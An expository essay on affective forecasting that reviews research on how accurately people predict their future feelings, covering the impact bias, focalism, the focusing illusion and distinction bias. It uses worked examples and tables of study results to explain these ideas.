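# Affective forecasting and how people later evaluate their choices

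## What people predict and what they later report

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future feelings. Psychologists and economists study it because people base their choices partly on these predictions. Someone may take a job because they expect to enjoy it, or put off an operation because they expect to hate it. In most studies, researchers ask people how they expect to feel, wait, and then ask them how they do feel. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers ask each time.

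Suppose Helen is offered a better-paid job in another city. To decide whether to take it, she has to predict what will happen, such as whether the salary will cover the higher rent, whether she will get on with the new team, and how often her old friends will visit. She also has to predict how she will feel about these things. She can be right about the events but wrong about her feelings. For example, her friends may visit twice a year, as she expected, but she may mind far less than she expected. Or she may know that a bad manager would make her miserable, but not foresee that her new manager will be bad.

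The psychologists Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, pointed out that nearly all earlier research on prediction had concerned outside events or people's own behaviour. They argued that people often want to know about future events because they want to know how happy they will be. Predicting events is enough to predict feelings only if a person knows how much happiness the events will bring and how long it will last.

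Researchers who test forecasts of feeling need to choose predictable events or at least check whether events went as expected. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked each participant to name a personal event that was almost certain to happen on a known date about four weeks later, such as a grandson's first birthday. They excluded football matches and job interviews because their results were uncertain. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked people each morning what they least looked forward to that day, and each evening whether it had gone as expected. In 176 of the 703 evening surveys, the answer was "not at all". The researchers dropped the 28 cases in which the event had clearly not taken place but kept the rest, so some of the error they measured may come from people picturing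 the wrong event.

### The parts of a forecast

Wilson and Gilbert divide an affective forecast into four parts: valence (whether the feeling is good or bad), the specific emotions, their intensity and their duration. Helen might expect the move to feel good overall and to make her proud but also lonely, and she might expect these emotions to be strong and to last a year.

People can usually predict whether an event will make them feel better or worse. In one experiment, some students competed for a hypothetical date and others only imagined competing. All those who imagined it expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the students who actually won were, on average, in a better mood than those who lost. But that is rarely enough to make a decision. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) note that people deciding what to work for also need to know how strong their reactions will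 be and how long they will last. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues particularly emphasize duration. Most people know that divorce is painful, and whether they go through with one depends partly on how long they expect the pain to last.

The kind of emotion matters because different emotions lead to different behaviour. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which women read about a job interview containing sexually harassing questions and predicted that they would mainly feel angry. Women who faced the same questions in what they took to be a real interview mainly felt afraid. The forecasters correctly predicted an unpleasant feeling, but a woman who expects to be angry may plan to object on the spot and then be too frightened to do it. Some researchers score each emotion separately, while others rate feelings on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to highly aroused. Patel and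 Urry (2024) suggest in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* that this choice of measure may account for some of the disagreement about how well people forecast their feelings, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

Errors in predicting how strong a feeling will be are hard to separate from errors in predicting how long it will last. A feeling rises after an event, peaks and fades, and people can misjudge any of these stages. In a study of college football, fans overestimated how happy they would be the day after their team won. They may have overestimated their happiness right after the game, or predicted it correctly but expected it to last longer than it did. A single measurement the next day does not show which error they made. Wilson and Gilbert therefore use a broad term, impact bias, for overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect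 one's feelings.

### Kinds of utility

Economists call what a choice brings "utility", but the word's meaning has changed. For Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, it meant pleasure and pain. In modern economics, it means the weight that an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, show how much the two can differ with the example of a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters. One toaster works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, even though one of them hurts him.

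Their four main terms can all be applied to Helen's move. Decision utility is the weight the new job carries in her choice, and one measure of it is the pay cut she would accept to get the job. Predicted utility is how good or bad she believes the job will feel. Experienced utility is how it feels as she lives through it, on ordinary working days as well as on the day she signs the contract. Remembered utility is how good or bad the whole period seems to her when she looks back, and memory can distort it.

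A gap between predicted and experienced utility is a forecasting error, but a gap between predicted and decision utility need not be an error. Helen may expect to be less happy in the new city and still move there for her children's schooling. Her choice therefore does not reveal her forecast, and anyone who wants to know it has to ask her.

Economists had set experienced utility aside partly because they thought that nobody could measure it. Kahneman and colleagues answer that people's reports of pleasure and pain follow orderly patterns, similar from person to person, when the stimulus is a sugar solution or an electric shock. Researchers can therefore collect reports of "instant utility", the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, and build up from there. For an episode that lasts from time 0 to time T, with instant utility u(t), the measure of total utility is

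U = ∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero. This formula follows, given some technical assumptions, from three conditions. Adding a neutral stretch changes nothing; raising the utility of any moment does not make the whole worse; and replacing one part of an episode by a better part makes the whole better. If equal steps on the scale of instant utility stand for equal differences in feeling, v drops out and total utility is simply the area under the curve. Five days at +2 and two days at −1 then come to 8, in whatever order the days fall.

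The three authors apply their analysis only where someone has already judged, on separate grounds, that experienced utility is a relevant standard, and they accept that this does not cover every human outcome. A later article, *Back to Kahneman*, adds that the analysis is difficult to apply in practice, because the measurement has to capture everything relevant about each moment and the episode has to be independent of the others with which it might be combined. A minute of cold or noise may nearly meet these conditions, but moving to another city for a new job also changes how holidays, friendships and evenings at home feel, and it is hard to say where the episode ends.

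### What a later report can measure

A year after the move, a researcher could ask Helen three different questions. The first is how happy she is in general, which many studies ask with wording such as "in general these days". The second is how she feels about the outcome. Moeck and colleagues, for example, had people complete the statement that "this situation made me feel" sad, angry or relaxed. The third is whether she was right to take the job. Her answer to this third question is a later evaluation, which is a judgement of the choice after living with its consequences.

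Suppose she answers each on a scale from 0 to 10. She rates her general happiness 7, because she likes the city and has met someone. She rates the job 3, because the manager who hired her has left and the work is dull. She rates her choice 9, because her old firm was in visible trouble when she decided and closed two months later. All three answers are sincere, and they do not conflict. Now suppose she had predicted an 8 before the move. That forecast is 1 point too high compared with her general happiness and 5 points too high compared with her feelings about the job. The 9 can't be used to check the forecast, because it rates her decision and she had predicted a feeling.

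Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, proposed that participants asked to predict how they will feel in general may instead predict how they will feel about the event. If they later report their general feelings, the difference can look like a mistake in predicting emotion. Consistent with this, according to Patel and Urry's summary, people were more accurate when the later question referred to the event than when it asked only how they felt in general.

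Regret belongs with judgements of the choice, but it is also a feeling. Helen could feel a pang of regret on a bad Monday and still think she had chosen well. People can forecast regret as they can any other feeling, and *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports two studies of such forecasts, one with people who failed at a negotiation and one with students who got better marks than they had expected.

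### Absolute and relative accuracy

When a forecast and a later report concern the same thing, researchers can compare them in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close the predicted level of feeling is to the reported level. Relative accuracy, usually measured with a correlation, is how well predictions track which events will bring stronger feelings, or which people will have them. Moeck and colleagues give the example of someone who predicts that their good mood tomorrow will be 80 out of 100 and then reports 60. The forecast is 20 points too high, but if the person's usual level is 50, they were right to expect a better mood than usual.

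To illustrate the consequences with invented numbers, suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines each have three job offers, in Glasgow, Leeds and Cardiff. Each person predicts, from 0 to 100, how good life in each job would feel. Suppose also that each could then live through all three.

| | Forecasts (Glasgow, Leeds, Cardiff) | Experiences | Average forecast minus average experience | Average size of miss | Correlation |
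|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90, 70, 50 | 70, 50, 30 | +20 | 20 | +1 |
| Tom | 90, 50, 10 | 60, 50, 40 | 0 | 20 | +1 |
| Ines | 70, 50, 30 | 30, 50, 70 | 0 | 27 | −1 |

Ruth correctly picks Glasgow as the best of the three offers for her. She is also right about how much better it is than Leeds, so she would not overpay to get one rather than the other. But her forecasts are too high, which harms her when she compares an offer with something she already knows. If her present job feels like a 75 and she forecasts a 90 for Glasgow, she would pay to move. She would then end up at 70, worse off than if she had stayed.

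Tom also picks the right city, but he exaggerates the differences. He expects Glasgow to beat Leeds by 40 points, but it wins by only 10. If a point is worth £100 of salary a year to him, he will give up as much as £4,000 a year for an advantage worth £1,000. The stronger the feelings people expect from an outcome, the harder they also work to bring it about or avoid it, according to *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*. In one version of the dating experiment, which showed a mistake similar to Tom's, the experimenters offered students a herbal drug that would supposedly lift their mood. Students who imagined losing the date asked for a larger dose than students who had actually lost it.

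Ines's forecasts are exactly right on average, but they rank the three jobs in reverse order, so she takes the Glasgow job, which is the worst of the three for her. If she pays anything to have Glasgow rather than Leeds, she is paying to be 20 points worse off. A researcher would miss her error by comparing only averages, and would miss Ruth's and Tom's errors by looking only at correlations.

A correlation can also be calculated across people instead of across options, to measure whether those who predict stronger feelings later report stronger feelings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* gives the example of one student who expects to feel terrible after failing a test and feels only bad, and another who expects to feel moderately low and feels slightly low. Both overestimated, but their forecasts correctly indicated which of them would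 feel worse. That is useful to an HIV clinic that wants to know in advance which clients will most need a counsellor after a positive result. It is less useful to Ines, because cheerful people may predict and later report high scores for everything, which produces a good correlation across people even if none of them can tell which job would suit them. To choose well, a person needs forecasts that rank their own options correctly.

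Researchers can check this for small, repeated events, because the same person makes many forecasts and experiences the outcome each time. They mostly can't check it for choices like a job or a marriage. Someone who moves to Glasgow instead of Leeds never finds out how they would have felt in Leeds, so researchers can't compare the two.

Even the size of an absolute error depends on which report the forecast is compared with. Moeck and colleagues had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day. The next day, participants rated their feelings up to nine times during the day and once more in the evening, in retrospect. For negative feelings, the forecasts and evening ratings both averaged 29.5 out of 100, while the ratings made during the day averaged 23.7. On average, the forecasts matched remembered feelings almost exactly but were about a quarter higher than feelings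 reported at the time.

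## How accurately people predict their feelings

People are roughly right about most of their future feelings. Loewenstein and Schkade note in *Predicting Future Feelings* that people know, for example, that losing a job or failing an exam will make them feel bad, that the first days in a new job will be stressful, and that they will feel a "high" after a jog. Researchers have found errors mainly in the details, such as whether a liking will grow or fade, how bad a setback will feel, and how long the feeling will last.

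### Changes in liking

Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how their liking for something would change over a week of daily exposure, and then exposed them to it for that week. The pilot study used ice cream and the main study used plain yogurt, and both also used short pieces of music. People most often predicted that they would like the thing less by the end, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. Individuals' predicted changes had little or no correlation with their actual changes.

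Tastes stayed fairly stable over the week, so people who expected to like the yogurt about as much on Sunday as on Monday would usually have been close. But some people came to like it more and others less, and they could not predict which would happen to them. Noise may explain some of the missing correlation between predicted and actual changes. When a taste barely changes, the difference between two ratings comes largely from small inconsistencies in how people use the scale, which nobody can predict. Still, Rozin (2009) reported in a short column, *Paul Rozin*, that he and Karlene Hanko had found the same result with two new foods and two new body products, which people used for a week.

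### Break-ups, tenure and an election

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) studied events with more at stake. In three field studies, people predicted how happy they would be "in general" some time after a good or bad event. The researchers compared these forecasts with the general happiness of people who had been through the event. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

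The first study used questionnaires from 571 psychology students at the University of Texas. The 194 who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship predicted how happy they would be two months after one. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness reported by 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months. Students without a partner predicted how happy they would be six months into a relationship, and the researchers compared their predictions with the happiness reported by students who had been in one for six months or less.

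The second study concerned tenure, a permanent post for which American universities consider junior professors after some years. Thirty-three assistant professors predicted how happy they would be at various times, up to ten years after getting tenure or being denied it. Sixty-seven former assistant professors, 20 of whom had been denied tenure, reported how happy they were. In the third study, an experimenter approached 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, in which George Bush beat Ann Richards. The voters predicted how happy they would be a month after a win and after a loss. A month later, an experimenter reached 25 of them by telephone.

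| Event and time since | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up, up to 2 months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| New relationship, up to 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure refused, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |
| Tenure granted, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Own candidate lost, 1 month | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Own candidate won, 1 month | 4.90 | 4.40 |

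Students expected to be about a point and a half less happy after a break-up than students who had just had one actually were. The students who had just had a break-up were as happy as those who had never had one, who averaged 5.27. The professors knew that the disappointment would fade, and their forecasts for the second five years were close, but they misjudged how much of it would remain in the first five.

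Forecasts for good events were more accurate. Pooling the three studies, Gilbert and colleagues estimated the error at between 0.38 and 0.41 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones, on a scale from 0 (no systematic error) to 1 (the maximum). They suspected that people fail to foresee how far they will come to terms with bad outcomes. They also offered a simpler explanation, that the bad events in these studies may have been more extreme than the good ones, which would give people more room to exaggerate.

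The first two studies compared one group's forecasts with another group's reports, and the researchers acknowledged that the groups might differ. Students who dread break-ups may avoid relationships or cling to their partners, so those who go through a break-up may be the people who mind it least. Students imagining a break-up may also picture being left, while some in the comparison group had ended the relationship themselves. That second problem hardly arises with tenure, since almost no assistant professor wants to fail, but only seven people in the study had failed within the past five years. They were about half a point less happy than those who had succeeded, as were the people who had failed longer ago. With so few people, the researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance, so the study does not establish that being denied tenure has no effect on happiness. The election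 study is the best designed of the three because the same people made the forecasts and the reports, and no single voter could decide the result, but it is very small.

Richards's supporters mispredicted their opinion of Bush as well as their mood. Before the election, they rated how good a governor he would be, giving him an average of 2.93 out of 7. They expected to give him the same rating a month after the election if he won. Their actual rating by then was 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

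### The dispute over the question

All three field studies asked about happiness in general. Levine and colleagues accepted in 2012 that people in such studies reliably overestimate how strongly they will feel, but argued that part of the error comes from how the questions are worded.

A hypothetical voter expects that, a month after his candidate's defeat, he will still rate his feelings about it 3 out of 7. A researcher has him imagine the defeat and asks how happy he will be in general a month later. He assumes she means his feelings about the defeat and says 3. A month after the defeat, she calls him without mentioning the earlier survey, as the experimenter in Texas did, and asks how happy he is in general. He thinks about his whole life and says 5, so she records an error of two points. If she had asked how he felt about the election, he would have said 3 and she would have recorded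 no error.

The experiments that Patel and Urry summarize fit this account, because forecasts were more accurate when the later question named the event. Levine's group also found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies.

Gilbert and colleagues had answered this objection in advance. They asked forecasters to predict their general happiness because that was what they wanted to study. If forecasters did not realize that in a month they would mostly be thinking about other things, they had made a real mistake, which psychologists call focalism. The researchers also ran three laboratory studies that measured feelings only minutes after an unpleasant event, such as bad feedback about one's personality. Nobody could have forgotten the event by then, and people still felt better than forecasters had expected.

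Levine and colleagues would say that the invented voter answered 3 because he misunderstood the question, even though he can predict his feelings accurately, while Gilbert and colleagues would say that he understood it and predicted his feelings wrongly. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to make sure the voter knows the question covers his whole life. If he then answers 5, the first explanation is right, and if he still answers 3, the second is.

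Wilson and Gilbert replied to Levine's group in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), mostly by criticizing the meta-analysis. They objected that it left out many studies that contradicted its conclusion, used a faulty scheme for classifying studies, and miscoded some of the studies it included. They also objected that it averaged across experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. If one condition enlarges an error and another removes it, their average doesn't describe either condition. Levine's group answered that the pattern stayed the same whether or not they left out the disputed results and recoded others as their critics wanted. Forecasts were still more accurate when people reported their feelings about the event, or reported straight after it, than when they reported their general feelings after a delay. They also said that new analyses ruled out focalism as an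 explanation of their own experimental results.

Levine and colleagues accepted that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last, but disputed how far they overestimate the initial strength of those feelings. Lench, Levine and colleagues later developed this distinction in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, which presents a model that separates the intensity of an emotion from its frequency and from general mood. A month after his candidate loses an election, a voter's mood depends partly on how bad he feels when he thinks about the defeat and partly on how often he thinks about it, and he could predict the first correctly but misjudge the second. A summary of the group's research grant on Grantome describes preliminary findings that people overestimated how often they would feel an emotion and how long it would last, but predicted its intensity far more accurately.

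Which wording matters for a choice depends on what the person wants to know. If Helen wants to know whether moving will make her happier, she needs to predict her feelings in general, which people do less accurately, whether because they misread the question or because they forget the rest of their lives. If she wants to know how she will feel when she looks back on the decision, the question about the event is closer to what she needs, because anyone judging a past choice has that choice in mind. She may therefore predict her feelings about the move better than its effect on her happiness. Even if she predicts those feelings correctly, she would not know from that whether she will think she chose well.

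### Forecasts in everyday life

Mathieu and Gosling published a second meta-analysis in 2012. According to Moeck and colleagues, it found that forecasts tended to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. When a study asks each person about only one event, however, relative accuracy can only be measured by comparing people with one another.

Moeck and colleagues collected many forecasts from each person, so they could also compare different days for the same person. The 209 participants were adults in Australia, aged 18 to 71 and mostly women. They made daily forecasts and ratings of their feelings. They also predicted at the start how they would feel over the coming week, and rated the whole week at the end. The scales ran from 0 to 100 and covered four pleasant feelings (peaceful, relaxed, excited and enthusiastic) and four unpleasant ones (sad, dull, anxious and irritated).

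| | Forecast | Rating in retrospect | Ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling, next day | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Negative feeling, next day | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Positive feeling, next week | 46.7 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Negative feeling, next week | 39.7 | 31.6 | 23.7 |

People's daily forecasts of positive feeling were about 2 points higher than their evening ratings and about 3 points higher than their ratings during the day. They overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be. Their predictions of how relaxed and peaceful they would be were accurate or slightly too low.

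Daily forecasts of negative feeling matched the evening ratings but were higher than the ratings made in the moment. Moeck and colleagues suggest that people use memory both when they forecast and when they look back, whereas someone rating the present moment can notice how they feel. To see how this could produce the gap, suppose Ruth has an argument at noon on an otherwise calm day. Eight of her ratings of negative feeling are 15 and one is 90, so the average is about 23. In the evening she remembers the argument better than the quiet hours and rates the day 30. When she predicts the next day, she again thinks of what might upset her rather than the hours when nothing will happen, and again says 30.

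In a study of students on spring break, forecasts and memories of the holiday were also more emotional than the ratings students made during it. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020) reports the researchers' explanation that people think of a holiday as an intense experience and disregard its neutral moments. A forecast can therefore agree with a memory because both leave out those moments. But the ratings made at the time may also be inaccurate. Moeck's participants answered only 71 per cent of the daytime prompts, and if they ignored their phones more often when they were upset, the average for negative feeling would be too low.

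In Moeck and colleagues' study, the weekly forecast of negative feeling was 16 points higher than the ratings made at the time, or about two-thirds too high, and 8 points higher than people's ratings of the week in retrospect. The researchers describe the errors overall as small, which is fair for single days but not for this forecast. The result matters for the dispute over wording because the question mentioned no event, so participants could not have answered about one by mistake. They seem to have expected a worse week than they had.

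People were better at predicting how their feelings would compare with other people's than at predicting which of their own days would be good. When one person's forecasts of positive feeling averaged 10 points higher than another's, the first person's evening ratings were about 9 points higher. But when a person forecast a day 10 points better than their own usual forecast, their evening rating was only about 3 points better than usual. The figures for negative feeling were almost the same. When people choose between options, they need to predict differences in their own feelings, which is what participants did less well. People who expected a worse week reported worse moments during it, but their forecasts had no detectable relation to how they rated the week in retrospect. The researchers point to a programming error that reduced the number of these retrospective ratings to about 157.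 The smaller sample made the estimates less precise, but for negative feeling the estimate was almost exactly zero, and its margin of error was too narrow to include a relation as strong as the one with the momentary ratings.

In their second study, 69 students and alumni in the United States forecast their feelings about the least welcome event of each day for two weeks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. The error was about twice as large for boredom and anxiety, and the researchers found none for sadness and disgust. Forecasts of negative feeling averaged only 1.86, so these events left little room for a large error.

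People predicted differences between these events noticeably better than differences between days. When someone expected an event to be one point more unpleasant than their usual forecast, it turned out about half a point more unpleasant than usual. They made the forecast on the same day and knew which event they were predicting, whereas a forecast for "tomorrow" has to cover everything that might happen. The procedure may also have helped a little, because participants saw their own description of the event in the evening and said whether it had gone as expected before they rated their feelings. This could have reminded them of their forecast.

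A small average error can also hide large individual ones. Villinger and colleagues had 73 people in Germany predict how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, and then rate each meal as they finished it. The average forecast (79.9 out of 100) was close to the average enjoyment (80.8) because 30 people predicted too much enjoyment and 43 too little, and these errors largely cancelled out. The average gap between forecast and rating, regardless of direction, was 15.8 points, and for individual participants it ranged from 3 to 41. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because each person gave a single forecast for all their meals and enjoyment varies from meal to meal.

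### Underestimation and the impact bias

People sometimes feel better than they expected to. Moeck and colleagues cite Epley and Schroeder's finding that people underestimate how positive they will feel when they interact with strangers. This resembles the diary result, in which people got more pleasure than expected from something they were not looking forward to. Such a mistake is hard to correct through experience, because someone who expects a conversation on a train to be tedious may stay silent and never find out that they would have enjoyed it.

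Errors of this kind need not contradict the impact bias. A person who exaggerates how bad an event will be should predict too much negative feeling and too little positive feeling. In an election study from Patel and Urry's table of recent research, voters whose candidate lost had expected more negative and less positive feeling than they reported, and voters whose candidate won had made the opposite errors. Moeck and colleagues based their predictions on Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge's theory that people overestimate most when they expect an event to have a large effect, think it very likely, and feel that it is close.

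Results in the table are much more consistent for negative feelings than for positive ones. Of the 21 entries on negative feelings, 16 show overestimation and 2 show underestimation. Of the 17 on positive feelings, 6 show overestimation and 6 show underestimation. The remaining entries show no significant error, or an error in no particular direction. This count is rough, because some entries come from the same article and the table covers only recent studies of intensity. Researchers may also have been looking for errors. Patel and Urry note that 66 per cent of the articles in the meta-analyses by Levine's group and by Mathieu and Gosling focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles.

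People also overestimate how bad they will feel about bad events when both questions ask about the event itself, as Levine and colleagues wanted. Christophe and Hansenne asked 295 people how they would feel about a personal event four weeks away, and asked how they felt about it within eight hours of its end. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), the average forecast was 6.99 and the average report was 7.49. People felt better than they had expected after both good and bad events, and the difference was larger for the bad ones. The impact bias would predict this result for bad events but not for good ones.

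The evidence for the impact bias is therefore strongest for bad events, and the largest errors in these studies came when people predicted how they would feel in general over weeks, months or years. The error was usually much smaller when people predicted their feelings about the event itself and reported them soon afterwards. For good events, the studies don't consistently show that people overestimate or underestimate their feelings. If Helen dreads being lonely in the new city, she has some reason to think it will bother her less than she expects. But these studies give her no basis for raising or lowering her forecast of how much she will enjoy the job.

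## Errors in imagining an outcome

To predict how she will feel in the new city, Helen pictures a scene, such as her first day in a bigger office or a Sunday dinner alone, and notices how it makes her feel. The scene leaves out most of what her life there will contain. She may also base it on an unusual memory, or compare two jobs when she will experience only one.

### Thinking about one event

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) proposed that people think about a future event as if nothing else will be going on. A professor who imagines getting tenure does not also imagine an overdue chapter, next week's dinner party and a dead car battery. These things will take up her attention even if they don't make her happy or sad. She therefore overestimates how often she will think about tenure, and so how much it will affect her happiness. Focalism can occur with good events as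 well as bad ones, so it could explain why Democrats overestimated how happy they would be after Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996. People's ability to come to terms with bad outcomes could not explain this error, because the outcome was one they wanted.

The researchers tested the idea on 88 student football fans, one or two months before a game between the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech. The fans predicted how happy they would be, on a scale from 1 to 9, on the day of the game and each day of the following week, both for a win and for a loss. About half of them first filled in a diary of the future, which they thought was part of another study. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes and meals, on a date two or three days after the game, and then wrote down what they expected to do in each hour of that day. These students expected to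 think about the game less in the days after it than the other students did, and expected its result to affect their happiness less.

Two years later, Wilson and colleagues surveyed 263 fans at the same universities on Mondays or Tuesdays over five weeks, asking how happy they were. Their happiness did not depend on whether their team had won on Saturday. Some also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only 3 of their 283 answers mentioned the game. The moderate forecasts in the first study were therefore probably the more accurate ones, but they came from different people and concerned a different game.

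Only one of the studies compared the two kinds of forecast with the same people's later feelings, and it had 27 participants. The University of Virginia won the game. Students who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those who had filled it in had expected to be 0.08 points happier, but were 0.54 points less happy. The average error was 1.57 points without the diary and 0.62 with it, but the difference between the errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). A second test, designed around the pattern the researchers had predicted, was significant, but it was mainly a test of whether the forecasts made without the diary were higher than the other three averages. The diary group also began the study about three-quarters of a point happier, so they had less room on the scale to predict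 a rise.

The evidence that the diary changes forecasts is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more accurate. In another experiment, 73 students predicted how they would feel after an invented accident that killed the crews of a space shuttle and a space station. One version of the diary listed pleasant, unpleasant and neutral activities, and another only neutral ones, such as cooking. Both versions made the forecasts less extreme, by about the same amount. This suggests that people expected the activities to distract them, since cooking was unlikely to cheer them up after a disaster. In the last experiment, 62 students imagined an American victory over Iraq. Those who first thought about a typical weekday predicted a rise in happiness of 1.08 points, compared with 2.16 for the others. No one in the diary group guessed the diary's purpose.

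Wilson and colleagues also addressed the objection, which Levine's group later developed, that forecasters misunderstand a question about general happiness. They asked 15 students to predict how often they would be in good and bad moods after another football game, which their university won. The students predicted more good moods than they later reported (7.80 against 6.47) and fewer bad ones (1.80 against 3.53). This question seems hard to misread, though 15 people are too few to settle the dispute.

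The exercise takes little effort, and Helen could try it by writing down what she would do on an ordinary Tuesday in the new city, including the commute and the laundry. The researchers doubted that it would much improve forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralysed, because it is harder to look beyond such events and imagine an ordinary day.

### Living in California

Schkade and Kahneman described much the same error in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998) and called it the focusing illusion. When people judge a whole life while attending to one part of it, they give that part too much weight. The researchers surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own lives on a scale from −5 to +5, while others rated the life of a student "with your values and interests" at one of the other universities.

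| | California minus Midwest: own life | Predicted by Midwesterners | Predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |

Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. They correctly predicted that Californians would like their weather much better, but wrongly expected this to affect satisfaction with life as a whole. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for predicted satisfaction with climate, the predicted advantage in overall satisfaction was no longer statistically significant. The same was true when they adjusted for cultural opportunities, which students also overrated. Los Angeles has more museums and concerts than Columbus, Ohio, but students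 seldom go to them. Students also rated climate as slightly more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own (3.28 versus 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5).

The study did not follow anyone who moved. Californian students may differ from Midwestern ones in ways that affect their satisfaction, although the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and found the same result among white students alone. It is also unclear what the forecasters got wrong. If the sun makes a student's walk to class more pleasant every day, but she does not think of it when asked how satisfied she is with her life, California gives her more experienced utility without raising her rating. Schkade and Kahneman thought that the two regions did differ in how pleasant life felt, but that people were thinking about other things when they judged their lives. If so, the forecasters were wrong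 about how satisfied Californians would say they were, but may have been partly right about how their days felt.

The way researchers ask about happiness can also produce a focusing illusion. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. Wilson and colleagues found that people looking back on the 1996 election also overestimated how happy they had been afterwards, though by less than people had overestimated their happiness in advance.

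### Unusual memories

People often imagine an event by remembering one like it, and the examples that come to mind most easily tend to be unusual. Someone who has missed forty trains remembers the one that made her miss a wedding. If she does not realize how unusual it was, she will expect the next missed train to feel similarly bad.

Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005), in *The least likely of times*, ran three studies of how remembering past events affects forecasts of feelings. In one, described in PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias*, 62 subway passengers recalled missing a train and predicted how they would feel if they missed one that day. Some were asked to recall any one occasion, some the worst occasion and some several. The first group recalled occasions about as bad as the second group did, but only the first group made extreme forecasts. The second group seem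 to have allowed for the worst occasion being unusual, and the third had also recalled milder occasions.

According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers therefore advised someone who dreads the dentist because of one terrible visit to recall it deliberately, as an example of how bad a visit can be. This should make the forecast more moderate. Testing whether it also makes the forecast more accurate would require comparing it with how people feel in the dentist's chair, not just with other forecasts.

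The same habit may affect predictions of events as well as feelings. Morewedge and Todorov (2012) tested in four experiments whether people give too much weight to someone's unusual past behaviour when they predict what that person will do. If Helen remembers her future manager mainly for one outburst at a conference, she may expect more outbursts than will occur.

More experience does not always correct such mistakes, even though it supplies more ordinary examples. Crawford and Marsh (2023), in *Time heals all wounds?*, cite a study by Ayton and colleagues in which people who had already failed a driving test were no better at predicting how they would feel after failing again.

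### Comparing options side by side

People usually compare options when choosing, and then live with only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argued that comparing options makes small differences look more important than they will feel. Someone choosing between a dull job at $70,000 and an interesting one at $60,000 sees a gap of $10,000. Once she has taken a job, she sees one salary and has only a rough sense of whether it is good or bad. She may therefore give up interesting work for extra money she would hardly have missed.

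Let J(x) be how happy people expect to be with an amount x when they see it next to other amounts, and S(x) how happy they are with x when they see it alone. The error in predicting the difference between two amounts is then

[J(x₂) − J(x₁)] − [S(x₂) − S(x₁)]

Hsee and Zhang expected ratings to rise steadily when people compare outcomes side by side (J). When people experience one outcome alone (S), they expected ratings to resemble a step, rising sharply where the outcome changes from bad to good and staying nearly flat on either side. They therefore predicted that people would exaggerate the effect of differences of degree, such as a gain of $2,000 against one of $4,000, but not differences of kind, such as a gain against a loss. The position of the step depends on what people know. If Helen learns that everyone else on her team earns $65,000, a salary of $60,000 may start to feel bad and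 one of $70,000 good, and she would be right to expect the difference to matter.

Hsee and Zhang had 249 students imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four possible results together and predicted how happy each would make them on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each saw a single result and rated how happy they would be with it.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four results seen together | Happiness, one result seen alone |
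|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the results expected to be 5.20 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who saw only one result, the difference was 0.72 points, so the first group overestimated it by 4.48 points, more than half the length of the scale. The comparison also made 80 sales look bad, whereas students who saw only that result were pleased with it, presumably because 80 strangers had bought their poems. Students who saw all the results rated selling nothing at 1.66 and, as the theory predicted, did not exaggerate the difference between selling nothing and selling 80 copies.

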